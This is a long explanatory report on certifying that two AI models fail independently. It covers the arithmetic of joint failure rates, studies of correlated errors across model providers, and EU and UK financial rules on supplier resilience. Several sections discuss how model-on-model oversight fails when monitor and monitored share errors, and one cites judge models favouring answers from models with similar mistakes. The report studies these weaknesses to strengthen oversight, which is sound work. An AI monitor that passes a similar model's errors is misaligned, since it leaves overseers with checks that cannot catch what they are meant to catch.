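# Certifying that two AI models fail independently: what an auditor would need

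## What would a certificate of independence between two AI models say?

A certificate of failure independence would be a formal statement, issued by a body with no stake in the result, of how often two AI models go wrong on the same cases. The idea comes up because organisations now often use a second model to catch the first one's errors or to take over when the first stops working. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as a default tool of AI oversight, with models grading benchmark answers, filtering training data and monitoring systems in use. Every such arrangement assumes that the checker and the model it checks fail differently, but according to the paper, hardly anyone tests this assumption.

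Suppose a bank screens its payments with two models, A and B, and lets a payment through only if both find no fraud. Model A misses 2% of frauds and model B misses 3% (invented figures). Multiplying these rates gives 0.06%, or six missed frauds in every ten thousand. Nobody has measured how often both models miss the same fraud, so this estimate rests on the assumption that they fail independently.

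In this example, a failure is a fraudulent payment that a model passes as clean, so the percentages are shares of the frauds, not of all payments. A joint failure is a fraud that both models miss, and under the bank's rule these are the only frauds that get paid. The joint failure rate is the share of frauds that both models miss. Failure independence means that this rate equals the product of the two models' separate failure rates. B then misses 3% of the frauds that A missed, the same as its rate for all frauds.

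### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose the bank goes through its known frauds and records a 1 for each one A missed and a 0 for each one A caught, then does the same for B. The failure correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two records. It is positive when A and B tend to miss the same frauds and negative when they tend to miss different ones. For yes/no records, unlike most quantities, zero correlation is equivalent to independence.

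The joint failure rate follows in two steps. Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates. The covariance of the columns is the joint rate minus p1·p2, and the standard deviation of a yes/no column with rate p is √(p(1−p)). Since correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations,

joint failure rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The term p1·p2 is the joint failure rate if the models fail independently, and the rest is the increase from their tendency to fail together. For the bank, the formula is 0.0006 + ρ × 0.0239. At ρ = 0.3 that is about 0.0078, so both models miss the same 0.78% of frauds, about 13 times the rate under independence.

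| Failure correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the independent rate | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 1 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.30% | 5 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.78% | 13 | 61% |
| 0.81 (the maximum) | 2.00% | 33 | 0% |

The table stops at 2% because two models cannot both miss more frauds than the better one misses alone. At that ceiling, B catches none of the frauds A misses, so the bank gains nothing by adding it. The floor is p1 + p2 − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, which here is zero. Gorbett and colleagues give both limits and the highest correlation that unequal miss rates allow, which is the ceiling minus p1·p2, divided by the square root in the formula above. For the bank, that maximum is 0.81. A reported correlation of 0.8 for this pair therefore means nearly complete overlap, though a reader might think it leaves more independence because they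 assume the maximum is 1.

Small correlations matter more than they look. A ρ of 0.025, which most people would call nothing, already doubles the bank's joint failure rate. And the multiplication gets more misleading as the models get better: cut both miss rates tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.3%, keep ρ at 0.3, and the joint rate is over 120 times the independent prediction. (It is also about a tenth of what it was before, so the better models are still worth having. It's the claim of independence that has got worse.)

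The bank should not choose A's partner by correlation alone, because a less correlated model can still raise the joint failure rate. Suppose it replaces B with a model C that misses 10% of frauds but whose correlation with A is only 0.15, half of B's. The joint failure rate rises slightly, to 0.83%, because C misses so much more on its own. Gorbett and colleagues make the same point about overseers in general.

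A second measure, the coincident-failure ratio, avoids some of this trouble with the scale of ρ. It is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate that independence predicts, so a ratio of 1 means independence. The bank at ρ = 0.3 has a ratio of 13. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on models that write, defend and attack software, builds a measurement protocol around this ratio, but it uses the letter ρ for the ratio rather than the correlation. In its setting, unlike the bank's, one model writes code and another reviews it. The two models never face the same task, so the ratio becomes the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the writer introduced divided by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted.

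So far this section has considered only missed frauds. False alarms are also failures, but dependence between the models makes them less of a problem for the bank. The bank holds up a genuine payment if either model objects, so it annoys fewer customers when both models wrongly object to the same payments than when they object to different ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves the general version. If failures are positively linked, multiplying success rates understates reliability when every component must succeed, and multiplying failure rates understates the chance that all components fail together when one success is enough. A certificate that doesn't say whether "failures" means missed frauds or false alarms could therefore reassure its reader about the wrong kind.

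### Different companies, different models, different failures

If asked why it believes its 0.06% figure, the bank will probably answer that A and B come from different companies. People call this diversity, but they also use the word to mean that the models are different or that their failures are different. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Provider diversity, the use of models from different companies, protects against an outage. If A's provider goes down, goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, B still runs. This still needs checking, because both companies may rent the same cloud. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that agents from different vendors can also share a layer of connecting software. If A is down and the bank stops payments until it returns, no extra fraud gets through. If the bank carries on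 with B alone, it misses 3% of frauds for as long as the outage lasts, whatever the joint failure rate was.

Two companies can host the same downloadable model, so a bank that buys from both is well protected against an outage but has no protection against a shared mistake. One company can also sell two quite different models, whose mistakes may overlap less, but a single power cut can take both offline. Models can also differ to varying degrees. Ghanem lists six things that a pair of systems may have in common: training data; lineage (the base weights a model started from and the models it was distilled from, meaning trained to imitate); training procedure and vendor; the surrounding tools and prompts; the method of checking; and the standard that the check is made against. Changing vendors removes the overlap in training procedure and part of the overlap in lineage. The training data typically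 still overlap, because vendors draw on much the same public text and code.

The bank is protected from a shared mistake only if the two models fail on different cases, and no inventory of companies and components can establish that they do. One reason is that some cases are hard for any model. Suppose one fraud in ten is well disguised and both models catch all the others. Then A must be missing 20% of the disguised frauds and B 30%. Even if the models share nothing and their misses among the disguised frauds are independent, both miss 6% of those, which is 0.6% of all frauds, ten times the 0.06% that the bank expected. Ghanem takes this mechanism from Eckhardt and Lee, who described it in 1985 for separately written versions of a program, and concludes that independence is a property of a pair of systems facing a particular mix of cases, not of one system or one vendor. A common cause,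 meaning a shared component, dataset or condition that makes both models fail, would add to the frauds that both miss.

How much changing the model or the vendor reduces joint failures has to be measured. In at least one large experiment, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing the model reduced joint failures, but changing the vendor as well did not reduce them further.

### Who would want one, and for what

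Five parties are involved in such a certificate: the providers that build the models, the deployer that uses them (here the bank), the auditor that examines the evidence, the certification body that issues the statement, and the regulator that may accept it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, classifies assessors by their interest in the outcome. An assessment is first-party when the supplier of the assessed item carries it out, second-party when a user or someone representing users does, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the item as a user. Hiring an outside firm doesn't by itself change the category. If the bank pays a consultancy to run the tests and controls its work, the assessment counts as the bank's own.

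The vocabulary allows a claim to be assessed, not only a product, and here the thing to assess is a claim. Neither provider sells the pair. The bank put A and B together, chose the rule that combines them and has the traffic on which they fail, so under these definitions the bank looks like the first party for a claim about the pair. The providers are more like suppliers of parts.

Providers presumably have mixed feelings about a certificate for a pair of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for deep third-party audits of the leading AI developers, lists the trust of cautious customers, an advantage in procurement and evidence to use in court as benefits of passing an audit. A certificate for a pair offers some of these benefits, but it also exposes a provider's errors next to a competitor's, and the result can change because the competitor updated its model. Providers may therefore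 be reluctant to open their records. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) already lists lack of access to information as a barrier to assessing single systems, and gives commercial confidentiality as one of the causes.

The bank wants to avoid investigating the models alone, and it wants evidence for its defense if both models miss the same problem and it is sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that independent assessments spare each deployer its own investigation and can document reasonable care before anything goes wrong. However, the proposal does not cover audits of companies that only deploy models, and the bank, which pairs A with B, is such a company.

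An auditor's needs are more practical: a claim precise enough to be false, test cases that the bank did not pick to flatter the result, and enough access to see which versions actually ran. The certification body needs a published requirement to decide against, and a way to suspend its statement when the facts change. The regulator wants to know whether the second model is really a safeguard or just a second invoice, and would like the answer in a form that allows comparison between banks. (ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. A supervisor's own examination of the pair would not be a certification, however thorough.)

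### A test result, an audit opinion and a certificate

These parties can easily misunderstand one another, because "independent assurance" can refer to three different documents. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes them.

Testing determines a characteristic of a thing by a specified method. "Of 50,000 known frauds, both models missed 390" is a test result. Even if accurate, it doesn't establish whether 390 is acceptable or whether those 50,000 frauds resemble next month's.

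An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other evidence to find out how far specified requirements are met. The auditor of the bank's two models would ask where the 50,000 frauds came from, who labelled them, which model versions ran and whether anyone dropped awkward cases. The auditor might accept the figure of 390 but find the sampling behind it unsound.

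A certificate goes further because someone reviews the evidence, decides that it demonstrates fulfilment of a stated requirement, and puts their name to that decision. This is called certification when an independent third party does it and a supplier's declaration when the supplier does. Later checks, known as surveillance, keep the statement valid, and accreditation is a further attestation that the certifier is competent to issue it. Carnahan and Phelps also warn that the requirement has to cover what the reader cares about. They give the example of a coffee pot certified for electrical safety under a standard that covers only the cord. A certificate for the bank's models that rested on the two companies having different owners would have the same flaw, because different ownership doesn't show that the models fail independently.

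Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate for systems of AI agents as a bound, the assumptions behind it, and a scope made up of the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the components are connected. The certificate doesn't apply outside that scope, and it lapses when a model is upgraded. Their bound is on the chance that every component succeeds, but a certificate of independence can take the same form. For the bank, the certification body might state with 95% confidence that these versions of A and B miss the same fraud in at most 1% of cases. The statement would cover frauds of the kinds and in the proportions the bank met this year, under the rule that both models must clear a payment. It would assume that the test frauds were a random sample of those the bank met. Whether to certify a ceiling like this one or independence itself is a separate decision, but the bank could at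 least be found to have exceeded the ceiling.

Nobody seems to issue a certificate of independence between two AI models today. The AI certificates that large companies hold mostly cover other matters. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft have obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what it does when problems emerge. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the bodies that issue those certificates. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it deals with the certifier's impartiality but not with whether two systems share a model. The UK government left certification of AI products out of its 2025 plans and discussed what might follow "should a regime emerge".

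A search in December 2026 found proposed methods and audit protocols, but no operating scheme that certifies failure independence between AI models. The search did not cover every private or sector-specific scheme, so one may exist. The proposals supply parts of a method. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an AI auditor from 0 to 3 on how little it shares with the system it audits, and allow no grade above 1 when either side withholds its lineage, because they do not treat unknown lineage as independent. But the proposals do not settle how much independence to require. Ghanem leaves the acceptable coincident-failure ratio to whoever is responsible for the system, and Ghanem and Al-Bander describe their own minimum grades as placeholders until someone has measured what each grade is worth.

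## Does a different provider mean different failures?

Models from different companies usually share slightly fewer failures than models from the same company, but some pairs from different companies share almost all of them. The bank makes shared failures a little less likely by buying A and B from separate companies, but it still doesn't know whether this pair misses the same frauds.

A rule such as "the checking model must come from another company" is attractive because an auditor can verify it from two invoices. Whether it is a good rule depends on how much it lowers the joint failure rate. Most researchers have measured something slightly different, so it matters what each number measures.

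### The starting point in 2025

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often both had picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong options at random would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

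This figure covers only cases where both models have failed, so it is not the joint failure rate. The bank couldn't use it, because there is only one way to miss a fraud, and two models that miss the same fraud always "agree", whatever their failure correlation. The figure does show that models tend to give the same wrong answers, which is a problem for anyone who treats a second model's agreement as confirmation.

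Kim and colleagues also estimated which factors are associated with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on 60% of their joint errors, so a rule requiring different providers would have left nearly all of the HELM overlap in place. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, the company effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

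Raw agreement has a flaw as a measure of similarity, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Then they work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With four options and 80% accuracy each, that is 0.8 × 0.8 for the right answer plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for the same wrong one, or 65.3%. Finally,

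CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. When models give plain yes/no verdicts, CAPA is close to the failure correlation if both err rarely and about equally often. For example, the bank's pair at ρ = 0.3 would have a CAPA of 0.29.

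Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The average CAPA rose with accuracy. If this trend continues, requiring different providers will ensure less independence with each generation. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and Goel and colleagues suspect that unusual architectures would not be enough to reverse it.

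They also tested models as judges of other models' free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The favouritism extended beyond the judge's own family to any model that made similar mistakes, so barring a company's models from judging each other would remove only part of it.

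### Models that write and inspect code

Writing code is closer to most work than answering multiple-choice questions is, and running a program shows whether it fails. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, which attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases.

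To measure how much the overlap weakens voting, they simulated majority votes among three programs on each test. A trio solved a problem only if the majority vote passed every test. They took each trio's gain, meaning its reliability minus the average reliability of its members, and divided it by the gain it would have made if each program's failures had fallen on the tests at random. The result was 0.43 for trios and 0.44 for groups of five, but 0.27 and 0.24 when all the programs came from one model. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

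This is good evidence for using a second model. It is weaker evidence for using a second company, because the mixed groups only had to contain two different models, and the twelve models included two versions of Claude Haiku and two models from OpenAI. Bhardwaj and colleagues did separate the effect of changing the model from that of changing the company, and found that changing the company added nothing. The "random" baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the lost gain reflects difficult tests rather than shared flaws in the models.

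Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like the others, whereas the 2025 papers found that they failed more like them. In the roughly 650 faulty programs they read, weaker models repeated the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them. Perhaps accurate models stop making the simple shared errors but still make the hard ones, in which case whether they fail more or less like other models depends on which kind the test exposes. An auditor can't assume either trend for a new pair.

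A recent repeat of an older experiment gives a cleaner comparison across companies. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated this with five AI coding agents running models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test and ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while independence predicts 115.

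Only 21 of the programs failed on any input. Among pairs of these programs from the same agent, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents. Four of the five agents ran only their own maker's models, so a different agent usually meant a different company, yet the share of pairs with identical failures was only about ten percentage points lower. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They were asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three.

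Voting still helped, cutting average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But none of the admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's agent, failed on any input. On this one task, using Codex alone would have worked better than mixing agents, though nobody could have known beforehand that Codex would be the best.

*Taxi* (2026) is closer to the bank's situation because its models screen cases instead of writing anything. Four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, decided whether 2,737 warnings from code scanners were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if they had erred independently. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, but excluding it barely changes the ratio (309 against an expected 65). All four agents used the same tools and step limit, so this shared setup may explain some of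 the overlap.

### Why lower correlation may barely help

Gorbett and colleagues directly measured the joint failure rate for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from five families: Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J. They judged claims from five datasets as true or false, and a joint failure, which the paper calls false agreement, occurred when both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. To compare families, the researchers took the verdicts from each model's internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes, rather than from the text the model wrote.

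With one type of probe, mass-mean, the failure correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the joint failure rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint failure rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This can happen because a lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the joint-failure formula and leaves p1·p2 alone. Some of the disappointing result was also an accident of the sample. Two of the families contained a single model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. That raised p1·p2 for the cross-family group. Leaving both families out gives a fairer comparison:

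| Probe | Pairs | Failure correlation | p1·p2 | Correlation term | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

With mass-mean probes, the models wrongly accepted about 21% of false claims. For two models with that error rate, the square-root factor in the formula is 0.166, so lowering the correlation by 0.07 reduces the rate at which both fail together by about 1.1 percentage points. That benefit disappears if the partner from another family errs on 25% of the claims instead of 21%. The drop in correlation is also uncertain, because Gorbett and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from chance among pairs of similar size.

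Correlation can matter a lot when both models rarely fail. The bank's models miss 2% and 3% of frauds, and at such low rates the correlation term makes up most of the joint failure rate. If the bank could cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, its joint failure rate would fall by about a quarter, from 0.92% to 0.68%. At the lower correlation, the second model could miss 5% of frauds instead of 3% and the joint failure rate would still be slightly below 0.92%. Nobody has shown that changing model families lowers the correlation that much in fraud screening, but Gorbett and colleagues found a small effect partly because they studied models that were often wrong.

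### Some pairs are much worse than others

The joint failure rates in that study ran from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, a range far wider than the one-point difference between families. Commercial models show a similar spread. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The failure correlation averaged 0.39 for models from different families and 0.44 for models from the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the three highest were all between models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3.

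The 0.44 is a rough figure because it comes from only two same-family pairs, and on a second task the family gap was about twice as large. Still, a panel with one judge per family did badly. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ̄ among k judges into a number of "effective votes", k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄), which is k if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93. Seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have had about 2.09, so the chosen seven were also more correlated than the full panel.

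To test whether all this overlap could come from sentences that are hard for everybody, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentences on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The shuffled errors correlated at only 0.06, so difficulty for people accounts for little of the 0.39 correlation, although models may find different sentences difficult.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares judges on two datasets and finds that the effect of model family differs between them. It also reports that the errors of two judges trained from the same Qwen base model by the same method, with only the random seed changed, correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model did reduce the overlap, but by less than one might expect given how similarly the two Qwen judges were trained.

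The overlap persists when models answer freely. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, with no clear difference between same-family pairs and others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Forecasts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. These correlations are also between the sizes of errors, so they can't be used directly in the bank's formula.

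Similarity between two models' responses may be a better guide to shared failures than the company name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models made by 20 providers. They compressed pairs of responses together with file compression. Two texts with common structure take up less space when compressed together than separately, and Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of this saving that the texts' lengths and characters alone would produce. Pairs of models whose responses were less similar by this measure picked the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested.

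The effect was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the effect is small partly because the models differ so little, even across 20 providers. Their measure could help the bank shortlist partners for A because it doesn't require labelled frauds, but it wouldn't show how many frauds the chosen pair misses.

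### The newest models

Most of the models above are at least a generation old. Few results cover the models of late 2026, but those that exist show no sign of independence. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests agents on 61 software tasks. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3, each completed 43 tasks and failed 18. If two such models failed independently, they would share about five failures. They share at least nine, because nine of the tasks were not completed by any model in the test. On the other tasks, the median overlap between two models' failures was 20%, or about three more shared failures. A typical pair therefore shares about twelve of its 18 failures, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 2.3 and a failure correlation of about 0.5.

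Leaving out the nine tasks that every model failed reduces the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.2. Removing shared failures necessarily lowers the correlation, so neither number is the "true" figure. But someone who wanted to advertise these models as diverse could omit those tasks and report only the lower number. GPT-6 Astra, which did slightly better overall with 17 failures, failed the same nine tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a larger study, also finds that GPT-5.5 and its peers still fail together.

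The most encouraging recent result comes from robot control. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 56 tests that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both failed. Claude alone solved 27, and Gemini alone solved 17. Some of these differences would probably appear between two runs of a single model, as the paper warns. The software around the model also matters. Astra solved 34% of the tests in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code, so whether two companies' models fail on the same cases may depend on the set-up.

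### What a provider count is worth

There is a reasonable case for the rule, because models from different companies overlap slightly less in their failures on average, and the bank can easily ask for a different provider. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), a team of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 22.99 on one set of diagnoses, compared with 21.38 for the best single model and between 18.35 and 20.17 for single-vendor teams. On another set, the mixed team did no better than the all-OpenAI team. It correctly diagnosed some cases that the OpenAI team had missed, but got as many others wrong because Gemini and Claude were both wrong and outvoted a correct answer.

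The trouble is that an auditor has to certify one particular pair, and the rule sorts particular pairs badly. It would have approved Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong in the HELM data. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. It would also have approved Ministral-3 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the one pair in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues for which voting among five programs did worse than the average single program. And it would have rejected GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, both from OpenAI, which was the most reliable pair they tested. (GPT-OSS alone was more reliable still, at 0.98 against 0.97, so the bank should also check whether a second model is worth having.)

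Ghanem calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, partly because vendors test their models against the same suites and so may overlook the same faults. That seems right, but the bank could still reasonably use the labels to choose which pairs to test first. It should not use them to estimate the joint failure rate, because two pairs that both satisfy the rule can differ far more from each other than the average cross-company pair differs from the average same-company pair.

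## What do regulators of critical sectors ask for today?

Regulators mostly want firms to be able to keep operating when a supplier fails. No rule in finance, health, defence or government purchasing seems to require anyone to measure whether two AI models fail on the same cases, and in energy only nuclear regulators come close to requiring it. Several official reports discuss the danger of such shared failures, but they are not binding.

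Officials often discuss outages and shared errors together with market concentration, where many firms buy from the same few suppliers and one outage can stop them all. The bank with models A and B will find plenty of law about outages, some about concentration and almost none about shared errors.

### The EU: a plan for leaving, and optional redundancy

The main EU law on this is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the technology services these firms buy, which seem to include AI models rented over the internet. Under DORA, a firm has a concentration risk if it depends so heavily on one critical supplier, or several related ones, that a supplier's "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" could stop the firm from doing something essential.

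Before the bank signs a contract for a service that supports a critical function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier, or on closely connected ones, for other critical services. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a different supplier. Article 28 also requires an exit strategy, for which the bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another company or in-house.

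None of this requires the bank to have two suppliers. It can rent A alone if it has considered the risk and has a plan for leaving the supplier. Under DORA, a firm "may" adopt a multi-vendor strategy, which sets out its main dependencies and the reasons for its mix of suppliers, but it doesn't have to.

The definition covers only a single supplier or a related group, so it doesn't fit two unrelated companies whose models miss the same frauds. This holds even if "shortfall" includes wrong answers as well as outages, as one could argue, since a model that misses frauds has fallen short. The Google and Writer models that chose the same wrong answer almost every time in the HELM data would count as two suppliers with no known connection, and so as an improvement on using one.

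DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee the sector's most important suppliers. Their first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, mainly cloud providers, telecoms operators, data vendors and consultancies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it. This oversight addresses outages and concentration. The supervisors will assess whether the listed companies can keep their services to financial firms resilient, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports.

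The EU's AI Act comes closer to the subject of errors. Article 15 obliges the companies that build high-risk AI systems to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to do it. So resilience is the duty, and redundancy is a permitted means. Nothing in the article requires the backup to differ from the system it backs up. Two copies of one model on two servers are redundant in the ordinary engineering sense, though they make the same mistakes. (The EU amended the Act in 2026 and put back the start of its high-risk duties, to December 2027 for most uses.)

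Article 15 also requires the builder of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy. If a company sold A and B as one such system and declared the share of frauds the combination misses, that figure would be the joint failure rate. But the bank's screen isn't a high-risk system, because the Act counts credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

### Britain's critical third parties

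The UK oversees important suppliers to finance under a regime called Critical Third Parties. The Treasury designates a supplier if, for example, its disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee it jointly. They can set and enforce rules for the supplier, gather information and conduct investigations (HM Treasury, 2024).

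The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. They were designated because so many organisations depend on them. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four companies for their infrastructure. An outage at cloud companies in October 2025 had already affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

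In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. None of the nine is listed as a developer of AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build models and sell them through their clouds, but it is unclear from the announcements whether those models are among the services under oversight. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports only that oversight covers specific systemic services, such as certain technology platforms, and not the companies' entire operations.

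Even if the regulators decided that a hosted model was a critical third-party service, they would check whether it keeps running. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of the services. A designated company must identify and manage risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. The bank remains responsible for checking its suppliers and for its own contingency plans.

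Form3 handles payments and runs its services on several companies' clouds at once, so that payments can continue if one cloud goes down. The copies of its software are interchangeable, so an error in the software would presumably appear on every cloud.

Some people in the UK want regulators to oversee AI developers too. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance, but so far the government has acted only on cloud providers. Stanciuc (2026), in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models*, reports that in July Sheldon Mills of the FCA suggested the UK review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating, because they shape people's decisions about money. His suggestion is still only under discussion, and it concerns the models' influence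 on customers, not whether they fail together.

### Where central banks mention shared errors

British financial firms increasingly rely on AI built by others. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly important use third-party AI, up from 35% in 2024. Firms also reported more of these systems than in 2024, so the number using third-party AI must have grown by more than half.

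The 53% could in principle come from fifty different suppliers, so it doesn't measure concentration. How well firms know their systems matters more for an auditor. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, by their own account, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A vendor can give assurance about its own model but can't tell the bank which frauds a competitor's model misses, so vendor assurance can't cover the two models as a pair.

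The survey also shows that firms find this supervision hard. Some 54% said they had difficulty applying model risk management, the usual discipline for checking a bank's models, to vendors' models. Today 40% rate their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share to reach 63% within one to three years.

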